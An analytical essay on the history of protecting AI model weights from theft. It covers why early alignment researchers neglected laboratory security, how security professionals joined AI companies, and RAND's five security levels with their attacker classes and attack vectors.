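Early alignment researchers may have thought weights were not worth guarding because anyone could retrain them, but this explanation is entirely inferred, as nobody in these texts gives it. *Superintelligence* offers some support. In it, Bostrom wrote that AI research "requires only a personal computer", though he also said the first human-level system might need expensive supercomputers. If a small team could build such a system on modest hardware, the ideas behind it would be worth more than its weights. By the time of GPT-4, training cost far too much for this reasoning to hold.

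The models of 2016 were cheap to retrain, which explains why nobody guarded them. But this is a poor explanation for the lack of planning, because alignment researchers were mainly worried about a future AGI, and nobody expected the theft of an AGI to be harmless. An AGI small enough to run on a personal computer would also be much easier to steal than several terabytes of weights.

#### Open publication

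Participants described the field's openness at length, but its link to the neglect of security is again an inference. In 2016, according to Bostrom, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, and staff and interns carried ideas from one company to another. With so much already shared, a spy would have learned little more.

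Bostrom's paper contains a small model, which he called too simple to be realistic, that helps to show how much this matters. Suppose building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate r per year. A lone researcher who works for y years finds a given idea with probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and all of them with probability pᵏ. A group of n researchers finds a given idea with probability

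q = 1 − e^(−nry)

so the group is (q/p)ᵏ times as likely to succeed. Take ten researchers and ry = 0.1. Then p is about 0.095 and q about 0.63. If the AI needs only one idea, the group is 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the individual. If it needs five, and everyone has to find all of them alone, the group is about 13,000 times as likely.

If four of the five ideas become public, the individual's disadvantage falls from 13,000 to 6.6. A thief who stole the same four ideas would gain exactly as much, but he would have no reason to steal them until developers started keeping them secret, because in an open field he could read them for free.

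The safety community argued about secrecy, but mainly about how much of it developers should choose. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, describes a community divided between fear of concentrated power and fear of misuse, and recommends a compromise. *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness*, a review of an essay against secrecy, notes that secrecy hides a technology from outsiders "barring leaks, infiltration, or outright capture in war", which are the threats that weight security has to address.

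#### Security as the company's own business

An alignment researcher might reasonably have left network security to the companies, which have commercial reasons to protect their property. MIRI's second dialogue on security mindset, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), contains a hint of this attitude. A character who works in computer security says that a smart "ordinary paranoid" could look up how people usually protect a very simple internet-connected system. She is alarmed only by systems so new that their builders would have to invent the best practices themselves. A frontier laboratory's network is far from simple, so the passage is only weak evidence that alignment researchers saw laboratory networks as the easier case.

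Zabel and Muehlhauser thought a security worker who cared about catastrophic risks could do a lot of good if she was better than whoever the company would have hired otherwise. By that standard, she would add little if the company could already hire someone good. When a reader asked about arguments against the career, Muehlhauser recalled that the main concern in earlier conversations had been how many high-impact roles there would be in the next couple of decades. He thought there would probably be fewer than in AI policy. Their post estimated that demand was then roughly three to 15 people. With so few openings, it was not obviously a mistake for a young researcher to choose something else.

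The argument is weak where it assumes that an ordinary security hire would be enough. A company protecting its commercial interests prepares for criminals and competitors, but may not prepare for the foreign intelligence services that Bostrom had warned about.

#### A shortage of practitioners

Zabel and Muehlhauser say that security expertise was scarce. Open Philanthropy had been looking for an expert since February 2018 without success, and its staff knew so little about the profession that they found candidates hard to judge. A commenter who had done some security work also reported that many acquaintances in the profession rejected the community's ideas about global catastrophes, though many had their own fears, such as surveillance leading to an irreversible totalitarian state. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that offering more money might not have been enough to recruit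 them.

#### Little recognition

Zabel and Muehlhauser also said that a security professional would probably gain less prestige from working for a safety funder or its grantees than for a large technology company. That explains why security professionals did not enter the field. The evidence about people already in AI is indirect. Bostrom noted that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publication builds their reputation, and that this probably matters most to the most talented young researchers. Someone who secures a laboratory's servers can't publish the details, and so can't build a reputation that way.

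Alignment researchers had their own way of earning a reputation. According to Arbital, anyone who claims to be an AI safety expert should have a record of finding structural flaws in proposed safety solutions. MIRI asked new researchers to write a simple program that would do something useful on an imaginary, unlimited computer or, if they didn't think they could, one that would destroy the world. Senior researchers then argued about what the program really did. Someone who spent that time on access controls would have had no comparable record. This probably influenced what people chose to work on, but the texts don't report anyone turning down security work for that reason.

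#### Doubts about stopping spies

Some people had heard the case for security and weren't convinced. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what the early atomic age can teach about AI, notes that American officials released the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, partly because they felt the Soviets could easily get most of its contents anyway. One reader of the study objected that spying could affect a race in too many ways for anyone to model reliably, and saw no support for making it a priority to prevent spying. The same reader pointed out that a project without secrets has no espionage to fear. This is a stated reason for doing nothing, but it comes from one commenter and applies only to developers willing to publish everything.

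### Composition or timing

Most of these explanations are versions of two. According to the first, early alignment researchers neglected laboratory security because they were trained to think about algorithms and arguments, and none of them were security professionals. According to the second, they would have neglected it whatever their training, because there was not yet much to steal. The two are hard to separate because security professionals joined the field in the same years that models became expensive and companies stopped releasing them.

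Open Philanthropy began its search a year before OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019, citing the risk of misuse. The people behind the search were funders, not security practitioners, and they saw the need by reasoning about future AI, as Bostrom had. The field therefore noticed the problem despite lacking both security practitioners and valuable weights.

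Biosecurity is a better comparison because researchers in that field already had dangerous secrets in 2018. Someone who studies defences against engineered diseases may write down weaknesses that would interest a state weapons programme. Zabel and Muehlhauser said that such concerns were already hampering their work. Open Philanthropy wanted its security expert to help biosecurity grantees as well, but it still could not find one, so a lack of secrets to protect cannot explain the failed search. A shortage of security people interested in catastrophic risks can, and high pay elsewhere can explain part of it too, though one failed search is not much evidence.

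Timing seems to better explain the inaction before 2018, when few people in AI had secrets and even fewer expected AGI soon. The makeup of the field explains more of the delay after that, when some people wanted security work done but could not find anyone to do it. In 2022, Ladish and Heim were still urging the alignment and governance community to take information security seriously, starting with basic measures such as up-to-date software and strong multi-factor authentication.

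Company records would settle more than the public texts can. If each company built up its security team soon after training its first expensive unreleased model, regardless of who worked there, then timing mattered most. If companies that employed experienced security people early began protecting their models sooner than others with equally valuable ones, then who worked there mattered more. Internal documents from 2014 to 2021 would also show who raised the subject of theft, what their training was, and whether they then got a budget.

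## How security and intelligence professionals entered the field

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy began looking for a security expert to work full-time with the organisations it funded. Zabel and Muehlhauser described the job as judging which security measures were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, helping grantees adopt them, and drawing other security people into work on catastrophic risks. The job was still unfilled by mid-2019. Less than five years later, Anthropic alone had a few dozen security staff, and the leading AI companies have since recruited security chiefs from Netflix, Palantir and Amazon.

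### The search for an expert

Senior security professionals repeatedly told Open Philanthropy that it was a seller's market. Someone qualified for the job could instead run a large team at a technology company for a six- or seven-figure salary. The job also didn't match any title the profession recognised, such as chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of a company's security, so taking it was risky for anyone planning a conventional career.

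Choosing an expert was harder for a funder. The expert would learn where the grantees' defences were weakest, so a bad choice could do serious damage. A grantee with doubts about the expert might also have felt unable to refuse someone its funder had sent.

One reader of the 2019 post was puzzled, having hired security consultants a couple of times and found it about as hard as hiring anyone else. The reader thought a company could probably find someone to explain how to encrypt its cloud servers for $200 an hour or more. One of the post's two authors replied that they had in mind someone closer to a security officer, who could think through unfamiliar threats, including targeted attacks by states. Such people are much harder to find than consultants who know the standard practices.

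Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that most of the three to 15 people then needed would work on AI. They thought it more likely than not that in 2029 more than 25 security experts would be needed in jobs focused on catastrophic risks. They also called it "plausible" that the number would pass 75 if AGI projects grew and the attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

### Teaching security to people who already cared

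Because security professionals would not enter the field, Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people already worried about catastrophic risks learn security. Their best guess was that these people should train on a top industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps at the NSA or GCHQ, the American and British signals intelligence agencies. A commenter doubted that junior government jobs would offer good mentoring. Someone replied that a security clearance might give access to classified knowledge about repelling state hackers.

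One reader reported that the post's advice had prompted them to apply for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer at Google, which was due to start the following Tuesday.

Jeffrey Ladish took a similar path from inside the community. Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked him for comments on their 2019 post, so he already knew its argument when he joined Anthropic's security team. In his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he recalled that in 2022 he and Ben Mann were the entire team, both working on security part time. He said he had some experience defending AI companies, but much less than some of his audience. Ladish also tried to find more people for the field.

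A man he called Jarrah, presumably Jarrah Bloomfield, helped with the recruiting. Bloomfield wrote a guide to security careers for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their work. Ladish contributed to the guide, which appeared on a community forum in January 2023. Bloomfield argued that standard security advice is geared toward profit and regulation, so a security worker who understands what an organisation is trying to achieve can do more for it than an equally skilled one who doesn't.

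A reader, surprised by this, asked why an organisation couldn't just explain its worries to a contractor. The reply described two cases. In the first, a company with altruistic aims hired contractors to reduce the risk of an attack that would stop its work, and carefully explained its motives. The contractors still wrote policies suited to winning customers, including a warning to staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. In the second, the CISO of a large technology company heard about the harm that might follow if someone stole a powerful model from an AI start-up. His recommendations included cyber insurance, which would protect the start-up's finances. He agreed that insurance would do nothing about a foreign state using the model on its own citizens, but his first reaction was that nobody could sue the start-up for that. The person telling the story thought he was unused to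 considering risks beyond the company's survival, rather than callous.

These two anecdotes come from one person, but they show how a skilled defender can leave out the harm that matters most to the safety community. They don't show that every defender has to come from that community. The same reader suggested a consultancy that would advise organisations on managing outside contractors and help brief those contractors, so far fewer security professionals would need to be won over to the community's concerns.

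In April 2023, 80,000 Hours added information security to the careers it recommends most. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gave several reasons. The most telling was that AI companies often said these jobs were very important and difficult to fill. The choice also carried little risk, because someone who trained in security and never found a job at such a company would still have a well-paid profession. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment of security analysts to grow by 35 percent between 2021 and 2031.

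Interest in the problem grew. Ladish reported that about 100 people attended a gathering at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, and that many more were approaching him and 80,000 Hours. One mentor had spent several years telling security and IT workers that they didn't need to retrain as machine-learning researchers. He then found that people wanted to retrain as security specialists, and he thought an oversupply of them would be bad even for security.

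He reasoned that security depends on how people build and run the whole system. An engineer who manages servers well leaves fewer weaknesses to defend, and he admitted that such engineers could build more robust systems than he could. He thought an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist would probably be safer than one with a security team and no other technologists. AI safety organisations were also short of people to build and maintain cloud systems, including those they use to test models. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it fits the problem of weight theft, because an attacker may get in through any machine or program that handles the weights.

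### The companies hire

Jason Clinton became Anthropic's first CISO in April 2023, the same month 80,000 Hours changed its advice. According to his Databricks speaker biography, he had spent more than a decade at Google. His last job there was leading security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser, with a focus on advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and patient groups, many working for states, that break into a network and stay there.

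About nine months later, Clinton described his work in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. He was one of three senior leaders reporting to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and ran a small team that secured everything from data to buildings at a company of roughly 300 employees. Clinton said he probably spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file that contained the model weights.

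In February 2024, Ladish, who had left the company by then, said he understood the security team to have a few dozen people and to be due to double soon. If he was right, about one employee in ten worked on security. Anthropic later gave a similar proportion in the May 2025 version of its frontier safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It expected the policy's stricter security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees, counting "security-adjacent" work. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

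Anthropic also announced in October 2024 that it planned to build an in-house security team with expertise in advanced persistent threats, insider risk, incident response and secure design. It already had a few dozen security staff, so it presumably meant to add specialists. According to NBC Miami, the company confirmed in 2025 that it had built the team, but the report did not include the team's size. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to publish the size of their security teams either.

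These numbers are incomplete, but Anthropic alone probably had more than 25 security staff by early 2024, about halfway through the ten years, which would meet the lower forecast of 2019. If its team then doubled as planned, it would have come close to 75 before counting anyone at the other companies. On a generous count, the higher forecast has therefore very likely come true as well.

A strict count would be smaller, because Zabel and Muehlhauser were forecasting jobs focused on reducing catastrophic risks. It is hard to say whether someone who secures office laptops at Anthropic has such a job, because an attacker could use the laptops to reach the weights, but the work would look much the same at a bank.

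Zabel and Muehlhauser were also right that hiring would stay difficult. Clinton complained of an industry-wide shortage of qualified security engineers. "There are no AI security experts", he told VentureBeat, so he looked for the best security engineers who were willing to learn quickly.

Still, unlike Open Philanthropy, an AI company could offer Clinton the title of CISO, a team and a senior position at a well-known company. It also had its own systems to protect, so it didn't need someone who could advise a dozen different organisations without pressuring them. The obstacles of 2018 seem to have had as much to do with the employer as with the scarcity of talent.

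The timing also suggests that the 2023 career advice did little to staff the first large team, because anyone who started training from scratch that April was unlikely to be ready by the following February. Readers of the 2019 post had longer to train, and some may well work at AI companies now, but nobody appears to have counted them.

Later appointments followed the pattern of Clinton's. The Stack reported that Anthropic had hired Vitaly Gudanets, Netflix's head of security, as its new CISO, and that Clinton would stay on as his deputy. Before Netflix, Gudanets had spent over a decade at Google and risen to vice president of security engineering, according to Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. Google DeepMind put John Flynn, known as "Four", in charge of security in May 2024. He had managed security operations at Google from 2005 to 2011, then worked at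 Facebook, Uber and Amazon, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*.

### Recruits from intelligence and defence

Ladish wanted people from intelligence in particular because, in his view, governments have the best attackers, even though technology companies have most of the best defenders. Companies normally check their defences by paying penetration testers to break in, but Ladish thinks state hackers are much better than even the top testers. States can also do things a tester legally can't, such as placing a spy on the staff. A company that has never faced an attack by a state has no good way of knowing whether its defences would hold against one.

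The most prominent recruit is Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. OpenAI (2024) announced on 13 June that he had joined its board of directors and would sit on the Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board. Nakasone helped create US Cyber Command, the military's organisation for cyber operations, and led it longer than anyone else. He also led the NSA. In the announcement, OpenAI named its "sensitive model weights" among what it had to protect.

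Nakasone knows better than almost anyone what foreign intelligence services can do. As a board member, he could press the company to prepare for them, but other people have to build the defences.

His appointment also drew a hostile response. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, told people never to trust OpenAI or its products, as Roytburg (2024) reported in *Fortune*. Snowden said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board. OpenAI holds its customers' data as well as its weights, and the NSA collects communications, so users who fear surveillance have little reason to feel safer because the company has hired a surveillance expert. Whether the appointment helped therefore depends partly on which threats one is worried about, and the case for guarding weights is mostly about foreign states and criminals.

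OpenAI also hired Dane Stuckey as its CISO. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* counted him among security experts with military backgrounds, but cited only a job at Palantir. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes Palantir as a data company with extensive military and government work, so his military background may consist only of working for a military supplier. OpenAI attributed its tighter security to a broader programme of investment and said no particular incident had caused it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was also responding to American officials' warnings about industrial espionage, especially from China.

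Google DeepMind's recruits include people who had worked on defending against state attackers. Vijay Bolina, its CISO, previously held senior posts in government and industry helping organisations protect themselves from them, according to SANS Institute's *Vijay Bolina*. Mikel Rodriguez, who leads research in the company's Frontier & AGI Security Group, says he previously built the US Defense Department's AI red team at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, and co-created ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems.

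### Organisations between the companies and the state

RAND became the main meeting place for people who knew about AI risk and people who knew about espionage. Sella Nevo, who earlier led a flood-forecasting project at Google, directs RAND's Meselson Center, which works on threats from biology and emerging technologies. VentureBeat described his co-author Dan Lahav as an AI researcher. Lahav is now chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company formerly called Pattern Labs.

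RAND also had people with intelligence careers. Jason Matheny, who became its president in 2022, had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Jeff Alstott, another co-author of the 2024 report, had been a programme manager at IARPA. Matheny also belonged to the community concerned with catastrophic risk. He had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007 and had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

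After leaving Anthropic, Ladish founded Palisade Research outside the AI companies. The group studies misuse and demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers and the public. Lennart Heim, his earlier co-author, had come from AI governance.

The SL5 Task Force aims to let American AI companies reach the hardest of RAND's security levels within three to six months of deciding to. It is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a national security nonprofit. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, about 50 people take part. In one track, executives from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers meet national security officials. In another, engineers and researchers work on the technical problems in groups for machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

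Most of the 50 have other employers, and the published team has only six people. Lisa Thiergart leads the effort with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. Thiergart came from MIRI, where she had led research on technical AI governance. MIRI had called for strong operational security in 2017 but worked on other things.

### Who already had the concern

Most of the people who made preventing weight theft a cause within AI safety, including Zabel, Muehlhauser, Ladish, Heim and Thiergart, were worried about AI before they turned to security. They learned what they could about security, and the organisations around them hired or consulted people who knew more. Matheny was already worried about AI when he took his intelligence post.

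Clinton, Gudanets, Flynn and Stuckey came from outside, with long experience of protecting large companies. Nothing in their published careers suggests that they introduced their new employers to the idea that theft could be a catastrophe. Clinton told VentureBeat that Anthropic worried much more about proliferation, the spread of powerful technology to irresponsible people, than about losing valuable property. Zabel and Muehlhauser had published essentially that argument four years before Clinton joined. But Clinton already knew about state hackers from his work at Google, and he could turn a general worry into access rules, monitoring and a hiring plan.

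The cyber-insurance story shows why the distinction is useful. A CISO may know a lot about foreign intelligence services but consider only the company's losses. Safety researchers who fear a global catastrophe may not know how an attacker would break in.

Public documents may omit some influence in the other direction, because security professionals often give advice in private. In a footnote about biosecurity, Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that conversations with people in the national security community had been important in persuading them that some states probably still run biological weapons programmes. Similar conversations about AI could have shaped the funders' beliefs before 2019, though their post doesn't mention any.

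## RAND's five security levels

Security professionals give AI companies most of their advice in private, but *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and his co-authors, put a good deal of it into print. An interim version, with Jason Matheny among its authors, appeared in 2023, and the final report came out in May 2024. Nevo's team asked what a company would have to do if it wanted to keep its weights from a certain kind of attacker. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways of getting at the weights, estimated which attackers could use them, and described a level of security to match each class.

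### Interviews, evidence and scoring

The methodology chapter reports 32 interviews, but the conclusion reports 31 without explaining the difference. Eighteen of the experts worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and the others came from government, the security industry and insider-threat work. The 18 knew how those companies worked, but they also had a stake in how much security outsiders would come to expect of the companies.

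The team also read academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage, partly to find out whether anyone had carried out each attack. They listed an attack vector if there was public evidence that it had been used successfully. Without such evidence, it could still qualify if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public, or if most of those who commented thought it new but likely. Several attacks specific to AI qualified that way.

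The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. RAND showed them provisional scores, collected their objections, and then held workshops where they could argue in person. RAND asked them to start with the scores they thought were wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Because some answered with ranges or remarks instead of numbers, each published score is what Nevo's team calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. The team set aside claims that the record contradicted, such as an expert's claim that an attack was infeasible for a kind of attacker that had already carried it out several times.

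### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines its five classes of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
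| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but already has access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
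| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

By definition, each class can do everything the classes below it can. The budgets grow a millionfold from OC1 to OC5, in steps of ten or a hundred, so an operation can easily fall between two classes. RAND treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum.

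The OC classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. An operation by a capable hacking group counts as OC2 if the group puts little effort into it, and an intelligence agency may run operations of several classes at once. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but give top priority to only a handful. It cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, which fits that estimate, though the total presumably includes small operations. The danger an AI company faces from a given state therefore depends on how highly that state prioritises it, which outsiders can only guess.

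The budget covers only the operation, and a state brings tools it has already paid for. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese regulations require any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report software flaws to the government, which hands them to its own hackers. A state can also break into the channels people use to report flaws to software makers, and read about each zero-day before the maker fixes it. This helps explain why a ready supply of zero-days scores only 2 out of 5 for OC3 but 4 for OC4.

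### Attack vectors

A theft will often require several of RAND's 38 attack vectors, which fall into nine categories. Four involve software and logins: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers AI-specific methods, including distillation. The other four are access to hard-to-reach data and networks (by wiretapping, for instance), physical access to equipment, the supply chain, and human intelligence, which means recruiting people, pressuring them or placing them inside the company.

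The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, was a supply-chain attack. As Nevo described it to 80,000 Hours, attackers, probably a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a back door in SolarWinds software updates that about 18,000 organisations installed. The attackers chose more than 200 of these organisations for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and directed each of those intrusions by hand. They went undetected for about 14 months. Most of the victims' own defences did little to stop the malicious code because it came from a supplier they trusted.

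RAND scored the feasibility of each attack vector from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, a score of 5 means more than 80 percent, and each score in between covers 20 percentage points. RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with only the protections that everybody has, roughly SL1. If the vector involves defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-proof hardware, RAND assumed the company had that defence. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if other steps must follow. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the cost and the risk.

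### From a score to a level

RAND's rule for using the scores is simple. A countermeasure enters at the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1.

Take side-channel attacks. A computer gives off physical traces while it works, such as heat, noise and changes in its power use, and these can reveal what it is computing. Nevo's example for 80,000 Hours was RSA, a well-known form of encryption that raises one number to the power of another. A computer can do this efficiently by squaring repeatedly and adding an extra multiplication wherever the exponent has a 1 in binary. If the secret exponent is 13, which is 1101 in binary, the computer starts with x and calculates

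x → x² → x³ → x⁶ → x¹² → x¹³

The steps are square, multiply, square, square, multiply. A square followed by a multiplication stands for a 1, and a square on its own stands for a 0. Squaring and multiplying use different amounts of electricity, so someone who measures the power being used can work out the digits 1, 0, 1, which follow the leading 1 and complete the secret. If that secret unlocks the weights, the attacker is much closer to stealing them.

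RAND scores side-channel attacks at 1 for OC1 through OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. Because the score first rises at OC4, countermeasures start at SL4, whose benchmark includes protecting the weight store against the simplest side-channel attacks. SL5 adds stronger measures, such as deliberate noise and time delays that obscure the traces.

Nevo's team didn't apply the rule mechanically. Wiretapping and other eavesdropping scores 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, which points to SL3, but protecting the weight store from eavesdropping first appears in the benchmarks at SL4. SL2 already requires encrypted network traffic, which makes a wiretap less useful. RAND says that the benchmarks don't follow directly from the scores but also draw on the experts' advice about how measures work together and where a company needs a backup in case one fails.

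Applied to the whole table, the rule adds ten vectors at SL1, five at SL2, 14 at SL3, eight at SL4 and one at SL5. SL3 adds the most, partly because the scores for bribery and extortion rise from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3.

### The vectors that only states use

RAND draws attention to eight vectors that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for the state classes. Most involve people, hardware or buildings. An attacker might get a trained agent hired, gain financial or legal leverage over the company, get past the physical access controls, break into protected hardware, or send armed men. The others are side channels, back doors deliberately planted in security products, and model extraction, which tries to recover the weights by querying the model. The table also contains a ninth such vector, military takeover, which RAND may have left out of the count because it rises above 1 only at OC5.

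A criminal group with ten people and a million dollars would struggle with most of these. Some need legal protection or a willingness to use force, while others take longer than a business can wait. RAND notes that a state can train an agent long before picking a target, since many organisations choose their staff by similar criteria. A company whose threat model covers only criminals and competitors has little reason to pay for defences against any of the eight. If the company adds foreign intelligence services to that model, it has to start vetting investors and checking what information its hardware leaks.

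### The levels

The table below condenses RAND's benchmarks. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What the system should thwart | Typical attacker | Characteristic measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | Encrypted weights, ordinary cloud data centres, multifactor login, updates within about two weeks | No number given |
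| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | A lone professional hacker; a strong group making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, physical login keys, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews | No number given |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | A famous criminal group, industrial spies, a disgruntled employee | Centralised copies, a restricted interface to the weights, approval by several people, an insider threat programme | Two |
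| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers | Eight |

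Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated even while a processor is working on it. The benchmarks apply to five settings: training, research, the company's own use of the model, public access through an API, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines.

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. At SL1, the security team may be a single person, and a code sent by text message is enough as a second login factor. SL2 replaces the text message with a physical security key and requires security updates on personal devices within seven days. But the whole development team may still have access to the weights, and SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

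At SL3, a company has to assume that an attacker may be on its staff or may know its systems better than the people who built them. It gives fewer people access, limits what they can do with it, hires an elite outside team to attack its defences, and monitors its entire supply chain, including the air conditioners. Most of the urgent priorities that RAND listed for frontier companies in 2024 were measures of this kind, and RAND thought companies could complete most of the list within about a year. At SL4, a company also stops trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

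The last column lists multiple layers because any single control may fail. If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four, and about 0.4 percent with eight. The 50 percent figure is invented for illustration, and the chances can be multiplied this way only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight layers, or all eight rely on the same faulty program, compromising that administrator or program may be enough to get through them all.

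### Why SL5 was out of reach

RAND describes SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than SL4. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations of the corresponding class, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations of its own class. In 2024, RAND said that nobody could achieve SL5 yet.

Much of the difficulty is that customers expect to reach a model over the internet at any hour, whereas SL5 keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection. Nevo's team made an exception for copies that serve customers, but those copies need protection too. The team did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Companies would need new equipment, such as a device that stores the weights and runs the model but never releases the weights. Hardware security modules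 already do something like this for cryptographic keys.

Evidence from outside AI supported this pessimism. An American intelligence assessment had found that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US critical infrastructure. RAND concluded that even those industries, with their requirements and resources, do not reliably keep states out.

RAND left out measures that would need novel research, so the remaining work was mainly development. Even so, RAND suggested that it might take five years to develop and install the critical measures. It doubted that companies would start without being pushed, and expected them to need help from the national security community. Work on the problem has since begun, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, uses RAND's name for the goal and sets out a first version of the requirements for data centres.

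### Where the experts disagreed

The experts converged on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, which are meant to stop weak attackers. At SL3 they argued about details, such as whether to add or drop a few measures. They disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. According to RAND, some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, including the most capable states, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

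A company that accepted either of these opposite views would have little reason to pay for SL5. RAND's position lies between them and depends on a partial defence being worth its cost. That is easier to accept if the aim is to delay a theft for some months than if it is to prevent one forever. RAND's definition of SL5 gives no period or probability. One participant in an online debate took it to mean roughly that a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. Numbers like these would at least have let the experts establish whether they were disagreeing about the same thing.

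They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Nevo made the case for a small number in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He doubted that the head of any frontier company could name 50 employees whom she trusted with 98 percent confidence not to steal the weights. Even if she could, and all 50 had full access, the chance that none of them would leak the weights would be

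0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. With 20 people, the chance of a leak would still be about one in three.

The calculation depends heavily on the 98 percent figure, which is Nevo's illustration and not a measured rate. If each employee were 99.9 percent trustworthy, the chance of a leak among 50 would be about 5 percent. The calculation also assumes that employees act independently, although a company that treats its staff badly may give many of them a motive to leak at the same time. Still, nobody can check whether a particular colleague is 98 or 99.9 percent trustworthy, which is a good reason not to make security depend on it. To reduce the conflict with productivity, RAND suggests having employees work with the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, so more of them can do their jobs without full access.

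Experts had what RAND describes as a heated debate over output rate limits, which cap how much data can leave a system that has access to the weights. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others said they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were generally those likely to seriously harm productivity, collaboration or company culture.

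Many experts independently agreed on the importance of modern, well-built basic infrastructure, without which a security team can't monitor or control much. They also considered confidential computing the best next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. But they agreed more on which measures belong in a benchmark than on which of them improve security the most, so the report gives little help to a company that can afford only half the measures at some level and must choose among them.

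### How much weight the scores can bear

RAND had good reason to rely on expert judgement, because counting only published cases would underestimate what states can do. The victims of SolarWinds had intruders in their networks for over a year without knowing, and many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. But readers can't check judgements based on secret experience. RAND warns that its scores may be too low, since there are probably attacks that none of its experts had heard of. The scores could also be too high in places, if people who have spent their careers on state espionage tend to overestimate what it can do.

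The scores look more exact than they are. RAND's table omits the range of opinion behind each score and the number of experts who commented on it. Experts disagreed especially widely about side-channel attacks, which score 1 at OC3. If a few more pessimists had raised that score to 2, the rule would have moved the first countermeasures against these attacks from SL4 to SL3, and every company aiming for SL3 would have had to budget for them.

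The threshold is also rather high. Under the rule, a vector with a score of 1 needs no countermeasure, even though the attack may have up to a 20 percent chance of success. If ten attackers each had an independent 10 percent chance, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one would succeed. RAND notes that many attempts raise the overall risk. This matters most at the lowest security levels, because amateurs and petty criminals far outnumber intelligence services.

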